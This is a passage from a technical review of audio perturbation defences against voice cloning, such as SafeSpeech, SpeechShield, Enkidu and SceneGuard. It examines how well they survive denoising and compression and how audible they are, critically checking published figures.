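| RoVo, MP-SENet (DNS) | 51.5 / 77.8 | 68.7 / 89.1 | 87.1 / 76.6 |

Enhancement restored some SV2TTS cloning of speech protected by RoVo. The DNS version of MP-SENet recovered 40% of the loss by Resemblyzer's scores and 17% by ECAPA-TDNN's, compared with 97% and 65% for AntiFake. After Spectral Masking, however, AntiFake still blocked slightly more SV2TTS clones than RoVo did, whichever verifier was used.

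Kim and colleagues did not match the two defences for loudness, but the protected recordings have fairly similar predicted quality (1.97 to 2.91 for RoVo and 1.86 to 2.26 for AntiFake), so extra noise is unlikely to explain RoVo's advantage.

With YourTTS and AVC, enhancement often raised the rejection rate. The largest increase, from 70.7% to 96.3%, was with DeepFilterNet and YourTTS. Kim and colleagues found that the enhancers had badly distorted the protected speech. Such damage can be mistaken for surviving protection, but here it seems specific to RoVo, because DeepFilterNet left AntiFake recordings good enough for nearly half the YourTTS clones to pass.

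RoVo did less well in a listening test. Kim and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers to compare pairs of clips, and only about half of the ratings described RoVo-protected speech as very or somewhat similar to the original voice. After enhancement, about 80% described it as different. Kim and colleagues count the first result as evidence that RoVo keeps speech natural. But a protective perturbation should also keep the speaker recognisable to listeners, and the same result suggests that RoVo survives partly by giving this up, since a denoiser can hardly restore a voice that the recording no longer contains.

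In the test with Tortoise as an unseen cloning system, the Voice Bank version of MP-SENet weakened RoVo the most, lowering Resemblyzer's rejection rate from 72.4% to 41.4%. For this run the team switched off the stage that limits the size of the change, so the recordings may have sounded worse than in the main test. None of the processing was lossy compression, so it is only a prediction that a change in the loud parts of speech would survive MP3 well.

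### Noise tied to the harmonics

SpeechShield, the defence by Liu and colleagues, also optimises inside an encoder-decoder network, but it targets the harmonic structure of speech. During a vowel, the energy lies at multiples of the speaker's pitch, with quieter gaps between them. Denoisers use this structure to separate the voice from other sounds. Liu and colleagues found that the existing defences they examined left it mostly intact.

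Their loss has a term for the energy at the six lowest harmonics and another for spectral flatness, which for one short frame is

flatness = geometric mean of the magnitudes / arithmetic mean of the magnitudes.

If a harmonic has magnitude 9 and the gap beside it has magnitude 1, the geometric mean is 3, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the flatness is 3 / 5, or 0.6. Noise that raises the gap to 4 increases the flatness to 6 / 6.5, or 0.92. A flatness of 1 means that harmonics and gaps are equally strong. Liu and colleagues compute both terms on the speech that the surrogate model generates, and use the optimiser to find the change to the recording that produces that speech. The harmonic term had little effect on its own because DEMUCS could rebuild the harmonics from what it had learned about speech.

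For the denoising tests, they fine-tuned BERT-VITS2, which was also the surrogate model. The table gives the clones' WER in per cent, then their SIM. MDX23C and BS-RoFormer are networks that separate voices from music.

| Processing | SpeechShield | SafeSpeech | AntiFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener filter | 80.2 / 0.22 | 62.2 / 0.25 | 47.8 / 0.30 |
| Kalman filter | 93.1 / 0.15 | 91.3 / 0.13 | 39.5 / 0.26 |
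| Wavelet thresholding | 116.2 / 0.14 | 77.5 / 0.19 | 36.9 / 0.36 |
| DEMUCS | 92.9 / 0.13 | 51.2 / 0.30 | 34.1 / 0.39 |
| MDX23C | 91.9 / 0.14 | 49.8 / 0.34 | 30.0 / 0.44 |
| BS-RoFormer | 92.9 / 0.11 | 57.7 / 0.32 | 29.9 / 0.48 |

Without processing, SpeechShield's scores were 94.8% and 0.11, so DEMUCS barely changed them. The gap between SpeechShield and SafeSpeech is large with all three networks but disappears with the Kalman filter.

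The SafeSpeech column is also an outside check on that defence. Zhang and colleagues reported 57.3% and 0.284 after DEMUCS, close to the 51.2% and 0.30 here. However, another experiment in Liu and colleagues' paper gives a WER of only 31.9% for the same defence and denoiser, so the agreement may be partly luck. Liu and colleagues' scores for AntiFake and random noise before processing match those in the SafeSpeech paper to within rounding. Separate training runs seldom agree that closely, so Liu's team may have taken these scores from the earlier paper.

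MP3 compression lowered SpeechShield's WER from 96.8% to 90.4% and raised its SIM from 0.18 to 0.23. SafeSpeech's scores changed by almost the same amounts. Tying the noise to the harmonics seems to help against denoisers, but it gives no visible advantage against compression, where SafeSpeech was already doing well.

It is unclear whether the SpeechShield and SafeSpeech perturbations were equally loud. SpeechShield's signal-to-noise ratio of −2.53 dB would mean that its perturbation has 1.8 times the energy of the speech. A graph in Liu and colleagues' paper appears to put SafeSpeech in the same range, but SafeSpeech's designers report 17.8 dB. Either Liu and colleagues ran SafeSpeech far louder than intended, or they calculate the ratio differently.

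Part of SpeechShield's low ratio may come from changes in phase rather than noise. If a decoder reproduces every frequency at the right strength but with a random phase, the difference between the original and decoded waveforms has on average twice the energy of the speech. This gives a ratio of −3 dB even if the result sounds much like the original. Sample-by-sample ratios are therefore a poor guide to loudness for any defence that regenerates the audio, including RoVo. Predicted naturalness is more informative here. It is 2.12 for SpeechShield and 3.23 for speech with random noise, so listeners would almost certainly notice the change.

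### One pattern for every recording

*Enkidu* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) optimises the strength and phase of a reusable noise pattern for each speaker, 120 spectrogram frames long. Software then repeats the pattern end to end along the recording, cutting the last copy to fit. This step takes a tiny fraction of the recording's duration because the optimisation is already done.

There is reason to expect such a pattern to survive processing, because it has to work on sentences it was never fitted to and so can't depend much on exact sample values. The pattern also repeats, so if processing destroys one copy, others remain. Feng and colleagues also smooth it to avoid abrupt changes in the spectrum. But the random distortions used in training may also help it survive, so a good result can't be attributed to the pattern's form alone.

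The Enkidu evaluation used 100 recordings of one LibriSpeech speaker, 70% of them for optimisation. The published percentages fit a test set of 29 clips, where each clip accounts for 3.4 percentage points. The "shallow" protection rate is the share of clones that fail to match the protected recording, and the "deep" rate is the share that fail to match the original. Only the deep rate measures protection against impersonation. With Glow-TTS and the ECAPA-TDNN verifier, for example, the shallow rate is 100% but the deep rate is 69%, so almost a third of the clones still pass as the real speaker.

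Across six speech synthesis models and five verifiers, the deep rate averages 69%. It depends heavily on the verifier, from at most 31% with x-vectors to at least 90% with one called ERes2Net. The team then applied four operations:

- Rounding to 8 bits and conversion to a mel-spectrogram and back left the average shallow rates above 85%. In one case the deep rate rose from 69.0% to 75.9%, which is a difference of two clips.
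- Resampling to 8 kHz and back, and denoising with a Wiener filter, weakened protection slightly. The deep rate stayed above 60% in most combinations.

These results are compatible with good survival, but Enkidu's scores vary too much for a precise estimate. When Feng and colleagues raised the noise level from 0.5 to 0.6, the deep rate with ECAPA-TDNN fell from 62.1% to 34.5%, then returned to 62.1% at 0.7. A louder perturbation should not protect only about half as well, so much of this variation is probably chance.

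The four operations are also mild, with no lossy codec or neural denoiser among them. Enkidu is one of the few designs here with an outside evaluation, since Jin and colleagues include it in their benchmark, but they tested DEMUCS on SafeSpeech's perturbation, not Enkidu's.

Enkidu's pattern also noticeably degrades the speech. It lowers predicted quality from 3.41 to 3.01, and the protected speech scores 0.71 on short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which compares it with the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

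*FreeTalk* (Pu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a closely related defence. The two papers share most of their authors, so neither independently supports the other. FreeTalk's main version fits a new perturbation to each recording and confines it to the middle 60% of the spectrum, which is 1,600 to 6,400 Hz at a 16 kHz sampling rate. Small loudspeakers reproduce this range well, but resampling to 8 kHz would remove half of it, and a landline would pass only the part below 3,400 Hz.

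The paper describes the perturbation as robust but does not test this main version on processed recordings. During optimisation, Pu and colleagues apply the distortions that Pal and colleagues list for FreeTalk. An ablation shows that these distortions make the protection more effective on unprocessed recordings. With YourTTS, they raised the share of clones that ECAPA-TDNN rejected from 63% to 70%.

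Smoothing the noise had a much larger effect and weakened the protection, cutting rejections from 90% to 70% when the random distortions were on. Pu and colleagues say that smoothing improves the sound, but predicted quality showed no measurable gain. It fell from 3.30 to 3.23, a difference well within the spread between recordings.

FreeTalk contains one unintended test of survival. Its second version reuses one pattern per speaker, as Enkidu does, and passes the protected spectrogram through a light Wiener filter to clean up artefacts before publication, so its protection figures already reflect mild denoising. With a 30-frame pattern, ECAPA-TDNN still rejected between 72% and 100% of the clones made from new recordings. Without a run that omits the filter, it is unclear how much protection the filter removed.

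### Audible noise, and the difference between survival and strength

SceneGuard gives up on hiding the perturbation. Sang and Liu choose a background sound n that matches the scene of the recording and add it to the speech:

x'(t) = x(t) + γ · m(t) · n(t)

The optimiser adjusts the overall strength γ and a mask m(t), but not the noise waveform. The mask ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly the noise comes through at each moment. This design leaves little fine structure for a codec or filter to break, and because the noise is audible, an MP3 encoder has to use bits to encode it.

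Sang and Liu report that protection holds under all five operations they tried, including the low-pass filter and downsampling, which probably damaged the voice itself. Similarity between the protected and original recordings was 0.937 before processing, 0.901 after MP3 compression at 128 kbit/s, 0.899 at 64 kbit/s, and 0.745 after spectral subtraction, which estimates steady noise and subtracts it from the spectrum. The MP3 result is more useful than most because the paper states the bitrates. If compression had mainly removed the protective noise, similarity would have risen, but it fell.

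But the recordings had little protection to lose. The main reported effect is a 5.5% fall in speaker similarity, from 1.000 for a clean recording compared with itself to 0.945 for a protected recording compared with its original. Sang and Liu present this as a test against attackers who train on the recordings, but they did not train a speech synthesis model.

The SceneGuard paper compares its mask with other noise in the same loudness range, which few teams do. Random noise lowered similarity to 0.965 and Gaussian noise to 0.968, so ordinary noise achieves more than half of SceneGuard's effect. Scene noise without optimisation lowered it less, to 0.972. Optimising the mask therefore helps somewhat, but there is no sign that matching the noise to the scene does.

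Sang and Liu also stress that the 5.5% is highly significant, citing a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ from a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles. A test with that many shuffles can't produce a p-value much below 1 in 10,000. Significance also only means that the effect is unlikely to be zero, which was already clear because the comparison is between a recording and an exact copy of itself.

The zero-shot test did use cloned speech. Mean similarity to the speaker fell from 0.618 to 0.588, and the share of clones above 0.7 fell from 20.0% to 13.3%. Those percentages would fit a drop from three clones to two out of 15, or from six to four out of 30. The average clone from protected speech still scores well above 0.25, the threshold Zhang and colleagues use for successful cloning with the same encoder.

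The recordings become noticeably worse in quality for this small effect. They score between 2.03 and 2.22 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5; Sang and Liu consider 3.0 good. The words remain clear, with an intelligibility score (STOI) of 0.986 and a word error rate (WER) of 3.6%.

A defence can thus survive nearly everything and still be close to useless. What matters to the speaker is the product of two quantities:

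remaining effect = original effect × (1 − recovered share)

SafeSpeech lowered the similarity of clones by 0.400, and DEMUCS recovered 20% of that, leaving 0.320. SceneGuard lowered it by only 0.030, and would leave no more than that even if processing recovered nothing. The SafeSpeech test used fine-tuning and the SceneGuard test used zero-shot cloning, but that can hardly account for a tenfold difference. Comparing defences by the percentage of protection retained favours weak ones, because a small effect that survives intact scores higher than a large one that loses a fifth.

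SpeechShield withstood every denoiser in the table above, but when Liu and colleagues gave its protected recordings to the voice conversion system Seed-VC, the clones had a similarity of 0.79 even before any processing. They attribute this to Seed-VC's use of a speaker embedding averaged over time, which SpeechShield's loss does not target. Adding a term for the embedding to the loss reduced similarity to 0.19 in ten trials. They report no denoising or compression tests of that version, so their results don't show whether it would survive processing.

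## What surviving perturbations cost in audibility

SpeechShield and SceneGuard survive a good deal of processing, but listeners can hear the changes both make to a recording. Most defenders want a perturbation that nobody notices, and processing usually removes faint perturbations more easily. The trade-off is hard to judge from the published figures because researchers measure audibility in several ways and the results often disagree.

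### Ratios, predictions and listeners

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the speech x with that of the perturbation d:

SNR = 10 log₁₀( Σ x_i² / Σ d_i² )

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the energy of the perturbation. SNR does not depend on where the perturbation's energy lies in the recording. A perturbation under loud vowels has the same SNR as one of equal energy in the pauses, but listeners may hear only the one in the pauses.

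Predicted quality scores come from software. PESQ and STOI compare the protected recording with the original. NISQA and UTMOSv2 are neural networks that estimate listener ratings from the protected recording alone. Their developers trained them on human ratings of other kinds of speech and distortion, so their estimates for protective perturbations are less certain.

Speech with a higher SNR can have lower predicted quality. In tests of CloneShield on LibriSpeech, Li and colleagues report an SNR of 10.1 dB and a PESQ of 3.90 for perturbations computed against YourTTS. Those computed against XTTSv2 have about a third of the energy, with an SNR of 14.7 dB, but a PESQ of only 2.50. This may be because much of the YourTTS perturbation acts like a slight change of tone or timing, which SNR counts in full. The signal-to-distortion ratio usually ignores changes that a short filter could make, and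 by that measure the YourTTS perturbation is fainter, at 18.0 dB against 16.6 dB.

In a more extreme case from the same paper, a watermark 30.8 dB below the speech gets a PESQ of 3.67, and VoiceBox, a tool that disguises the speaker's identity, gets 3.69 with a change only 12.8 dB below the speech. VoiceBox's change has about 60 times the energy of the watermark.

Listening tests avoid these problems, but their results depend heavily on what listeners are asked. About 95% of Li and colleagues' listeners found the protected speech considerably close to the original in quality and timbre, but such speech could still contain audible noise. The ABX test is stricter. A listener hears the original, the protected version and a third clip, and decides which of the first two the third matches. If the perturbation is inaudible, about half the answers will be right.

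### What a budget of 8/255 means

SafeSpeech's budget of 8/255 follows a convention from image research, where it means 8 of a pixel's 255 brightness steps. In audio it is 0.0314 of the largest possible sample value, or about 30 dB below full scale. A perturbation at that level is less faint than it may seem, because listeners hear it against the speech, and the average level of speech is also far below full scale.

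If every sample of the perturbation sits at the limit, its average level is −30 dB. Speech in finished recordings often averages −20 dB, only 10 dB louder than the perturbation. Speech at −26 dB is 4 dB louder. If the perturbation's values are spread evenly between the positive and negative limits, the perturbation is 4.8 dB fainter.

This may explain why two papers disagree about how loud SafeSpeech is. Zhang and colleagues report an SNR of 16.0 dB before they add terms to limit audible noise. A perturbation at its limit throughout would have that SNR only if the speech averaged −14 dB, which is very loud for an audiobook, so theirs probably stayed well below the limit. The E2E-VGuard paper reports 7.6 dB, which would fit a perturbation at the limit throughout and speech at an ordinary −22.5 dB. SafeSpeech's algorithm, taken literally, produces such a perturbation. The same defence with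 the same budget can apparently differ by 8 dB in loudness.

The budget also does not account for frequency. A 3 kHz tone with an amplitude of 0.0314 is easy to hear in a quiet room, but many adults would miss a 16 kHz tone of the same amplitude.

### Hiding and surviving

At a moderate bitrate, a codec's rounding noise can be as strong as a perturbation at the masking threshold. To make the perturbation twice as large as that noise, the defender has to raise it 6 dB above the threshold, where listeners may hear it.

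Phones, small loudspeakers and common sampling rates preserve much of the range from about 2 to 5 kHz, where the ear is most sensitive, so perturbations that survive them tend to be easier to hear. In an invented example, listeners start to notice a perturbation at an amplitude of 1 between 1 and 4 kHz and at 3 above 8 kHz, and each unit of amplitude moves the speaker embedding by 1. A perturbation at both limits moves the embedding by 4. Resampling to 16 kHz removes everything above 8 kHz and reduces the effect to 1. To keep an effect of 4 after resampling, the defender has to raise the amplitude of the lower band to 4, which is 12 dB above its limit.

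AntiFake illustrates the pull towards less durable frequencies. Yu and colleagues found that perturbations with only a limit on their overall size were still audible, so they added a penalty

Σ_k W(f_k) · |d(f_k)|, with W(f) = (80 − L(f)) / 100.

Here d(f_k) is the strength of the perturbation in frequency band k, and L(f) is the level in decibels on an equal-loudness contour, a curve of how strong each frequency must be to sound equally loud. (The paper's prose describes the weight W as larger where hearing is poor, which is the reverse of this formula, but the formula matches the paper's stated numbers.) The optimiser incurs a smaller penalty for noise at very low and very high frequencies. The frequency filter that weakened AntiFake most in its original tests reduces sound in both ranges, which may partly explain the filter's effect.

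The penalty is fairly mild. A band where L is 0 dB has a weight of 0.8, and one where L is 30 dB has a weight of 0.5. Noise in the second band needs about 32 times the amplitude to sound as loud, but the first band's weight is only 1.6 times as large. The penalty also doesn't depend on the speech, so Yu and colleagues include SNR in the optimisation as a quick substitute for a masking model. SNR reflects the overall loudness of the speech, but not which sounds are covering the noise at a given moment.

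Under loud vowels, a perturbation can be both hidden and fairly durable against codecs, but that space is limited.

Making the perturbation louder helps less against denoisers than against codecs. Raising it from 17.8 dB below the speech to the same level as the speech multiplies its energy by 60, but multiplies the energy left after a Wiener filter by only about 16. A spectral gate that estimates noise from pauses raises its threshold to match the louder perturbation.

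Optimising over expected transformations reduces the conflict but does not remove it. In the earlier two-band example, the defender still needed 2.5 dB more noise to restore the full effect on an unprocessed file.

### How SafeSpeech sounds

Zhang and colleagues scored protected recordings with UTMOSv2, which predicts naturalness. AttackVC scored 4.29, SafeSpeech 3.02 and AntiFake 2.82. However, AttackVC protected much less against fine-tuning than the other two. On three of the five models, it lowered the clones' similarity to the speaker less than random noise did. SafeSpeech's advantage over AntiFake is more meaningful because SafeSpeech also disrupted fine-tuning more. The comparison has no score for unprotected speech, so it can't be used to calculate how much naturalness each method removed.

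Eighty people aged 18 to 40, recruited online, rated the naturalness of SafeSpeech recordings at 3.19 out of 5 (95% confidence interval ±0.19). On the scale they used, 3 means average quality, with noise and delays but understandable speech, and 4 means good quality with minimal noise. This rating is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the perturbation as imperceptible.

Zhang and colleagues call a score above 3 relatively high quality, citing the AntiFake paper. But that paper applied the rule to NISQA's predictions on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas Zhang and colleagues used human ratings from 0 to 5. Another part of their questionnaire provides a better reference. There, real speech scored 4.76 for quality and clones made from unprotected recordings scored 4.68. Quality and naturalness are different questions, but a gap of about 1.5 points suggests that the protected originals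 sounded clearly worse than those clones.

Listeners could still recognise the speaker in the protected recordings. Zhang and colleagues report that 98.3% of participants thought the protected and original recordings came from the same person. One of the three pairs contained two different speakers, so the figure is probably the share of correct answers over all pairs, 236 out of 240. Even if all four mistakes were on same-speaker pairs, listeners matched 97.5% of those pairs correctly. They spent an average of four minutes on 23 questions, which is long enough to recognise a voice but leaves little time to notice faint noise.

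Changing the budget shows how much protection each step in loudness buys. These results are for SPEC, with BERT-VITS2 fine-tuned on unprocessed recordings:

| Budget | Change in limit | SIM of clones | WER (%) | SIM with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | −6 dB | 0.302 | 76.1 | 0.584 |
| 8/255 | 0 dB | 0.204 | 99.6 | 0.472 |
| 16/255 | +6 dB | 0.093 | 105.4 | 0.433 |

Halving the limit leaves a mean SIM above the 0.25 threshold for successful cloning, though the clones are still hard to understand. Zhang and colleagues didn't put the quieter and louder versions through MP3 compression or a denoiser, so the table shows only how loudness affects protection before such processing. In their live experiment, which did test loudness and survival together, raising the protective sound from 40 to 50 dBA extended protection to F5-TTS but made the sound roughly twice as loud to people in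 the room.

### Two versions of SafeSpeech

SafeSpeech can add two terms to its loss to make the perturbation less audible. The first raises the STOI score. The standard form of STOI ignores sound above about 5 kHz, so this term does nothing about high-frequency hiss. The second is the distance between the spectra of the protected and original recordings:

‖ STFT(x + d) − STFT(x) ‖₂

The short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which splits sound into frequencies frame by frame, is linear, so the speech cancels out and the term equals ‖STFT(d)‖₂. The term therefore penalises energy in the perturbation d equally whether it falls under a vowel or in a pause.

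With the recommended weight on these terms, SNR rose from 16.0 to 17.8 dB, or about a third less noise energy. WER fell to 84.7%, compared with 99.6% for SPEC in the main results, while similarity hardly changed, from 0.204 to 0.223. Measured against clean speech, the quieter version loses about a fifth of SPEC's effect on intelligibility and a twentieth of its effect on the voice. The drop in WER is probably real, since SPEC's WER varied by only about four points between runs.

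The survival tests, which apply nine transformations ranging from resampling to MP3 compression, used SPEC, the louder version. The table's caption names SPEC, and the scores before any transformation match SPEC's exactly.

The naturalness score of 3.02 and the listener rating of 3.19 are both reported for SafeSpeech, but the team did not state which version they used. The quieter one seems more likely. Patch-To-All, another method in the comparison, has an SNR of 16.6 dB and a naturalness score of 2.52. SPEC without the extra terms has a lower SNR than that, so a naturalness score of 3.02 would be surprising, though not impossible, because SNR and predicted quality agree poorly. If the quieter version was used, the listeners rated a quieter perturbation than the one that survived the transformations.

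The denoising tests are ambiguous too, because the paper calls the protected audio SafeSpeech and gives no starting score. If Zhang and colleagues used the quieter version, the recovered shares after DEMUCS are lower than those calculated from SPEC:

| Score | Recovered share if the start was SPEC | If the start was the quieter version |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 56% | 45% |
| SIM | 20% | 16% |

In that case, the protection would have been weaker before denoising, and DEMUCS would have removed less of it. The scores after denoising are the same under both readings, so the uncertainty is only about how much protection DEMUCS removed.

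### A perturbation with a ceiling on audibility

Xu's defence, Silence-the-Mimic, controls audibility more directly by clamping each change to limits based on the masking threshold. The optimiser doesn't have to balance protection against a quality penalty, which helps explain why 80 iterations are enough.

The perturbation can exceed the masking threshold, however, because Xu also allows a change of 0.15 on a logarithmic scale in spectrogram cells where the speech is audible. If the logarithm is natural, that is a change of up to 16%, or 1.3 dB. Xu describes a stricter setting that leaves audible cells unchanged, but the published results all use the looser one. A 16% change everywhere would give an SNR of about 16 dB, similar to SafeSpeech's, but the noise would rise and fall with the speech, making it much harder to notice than steady hiss.

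Xu compared the method with VoiceGuard and with AntiFake at several weights on its quality penalty. The table gives the share of FreeVC clones that an ECAPA-TDNN verifier rejected, and two predicted quality scores for the protected recordings:

| Defence | Clones rejected | NISQA | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake, half of Xu's usual quality weight | 95.0% | 1.57 | 1.22 |
| AntiFake, usual weight | 77.6% | 3.22 | 1.95 |
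| AntiFake, double weight | 55.2% | 3.32 | 2.30 |
| AntiFake, five times the weight | 3.3% | 3.80 | 2.99 |
| VoiceGuard | 84.4% | 2.99 | 1.79 |
| Silence-the-Mimic | 98.8% | 3.80 | 2.86 |

At the same NISQA score, AntiFake stops almost no clones, while Silence-the-Mimic stops nearly all. This is strong evidence that the form of a perturbation matters as much as its loudness. But the advantage depends on the cloning model. It disappeared with TriAAN-VC, where Silence-the-Mimic stopped 65.6% of clones at a NISQA score of 2.86 and AntiFake with 1,000 iterations stopped 67.2% at 2.98.

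More noise also still helps protect against an unknown system. On the commercial service ElevenLabs, AntiFake stopped 81.8% of clones with a NISQA quality score of 2.30, while Silence-the-Mimic stopped 71.5% with a score of 3.37. Yu and colleagues had found a similar trade-off within AntiFake, where using four speaker encoders instead of one made the protection transfer far better but lowered NISQA from about 3.8 to 3.4.

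Xu ran no listening test, so all of the quality figures are predictions. One experiment suggests that the clamp doesn't guarantee inaudibility. For FreeVC and QuickVC, the loss includes a term that discourages abrupt changes over time. Without it, and with the same clamp, the NISQA score fell from 3.80 to 2.74 for FreeVC and from 3.64 to 2.83 for QuickVC, and Xu describes noticeable artefacts.

Part of the reason may be how the software turns the altered spectrogram back into sound. Neighbouring frames overlap by half, so each sample of the waveform combines two frames. If the perturbation changes them differently, the spectrogram of the resulting sound no longer matches the one the software clamped, and some cells may exceed their limits.

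Silence-the-Mimic held up well to simple processing in Xu's tests, but those tests included no lossy codec, denoiser or loudspeaker. Codecs are the most interesting omission because the clamp allows the largest relative changes in cells where the speech itself is inaudible, and encoders use the fewest bits there. The changes to audible cells should survive better. Compressing audio made with the loose and strict settings to MP3 at several bitrates would show how much of the method's durability comes from changes that listeners might hear.

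### What speakers might accept

These listening studies provide little evidence about what podcasters or voice actors would tolerate. Zhang and colleagues' participants did not know the speaker and heard a few short audiobook clips. Yu and colleagues ran a usability study with 24 people, but they used the System Usability Scale, which measures how easy a product is to use rather than how a recording sounds. A podcaster's audience may listen on headphones for an hour, and a voice actor's recordings also serve as samples of their professional work.

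The recording requirements of ACX, Amazon's marketplace for audiobook producers, offer a rough yardstick. ACX requires an average level between −23 and −18 dB and background noise no louder than −60 dB. With speech at −20 dB, the quieter version of SafeSpeech would average about −38 dB. If it is as strong in pauses as elsewhere, it would exceed ACX's noise limit by 22 dB. Even VoiceCloak's much smaller perturbation limit allows noise up to −54 dB, 6 dB above ACX's. A perturbation like Xu's, which gets fainter when the speech does, has a better chance of passing.

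People who post casual videos may care less about audibility, since street noise or music often covers the perturbation. An engineer who hears hiss in the pauses of a studio recording will normally run noise reduction before publishing, which may remove part of the protection.

Some designs avoid adding hiss. *ClearMask* (2025) presents a defence described in its title as noise-free. Its version for live speech, LiveMask, uses a frequency filter and artificial reverberation. Listeners may attribute such changes to a different microphone or room, and SNR would be a poor measure of how noticeable they are. A noise remover has less to remove from such a recording, but speech enhancement that reduces reverberation might undo part of the change.
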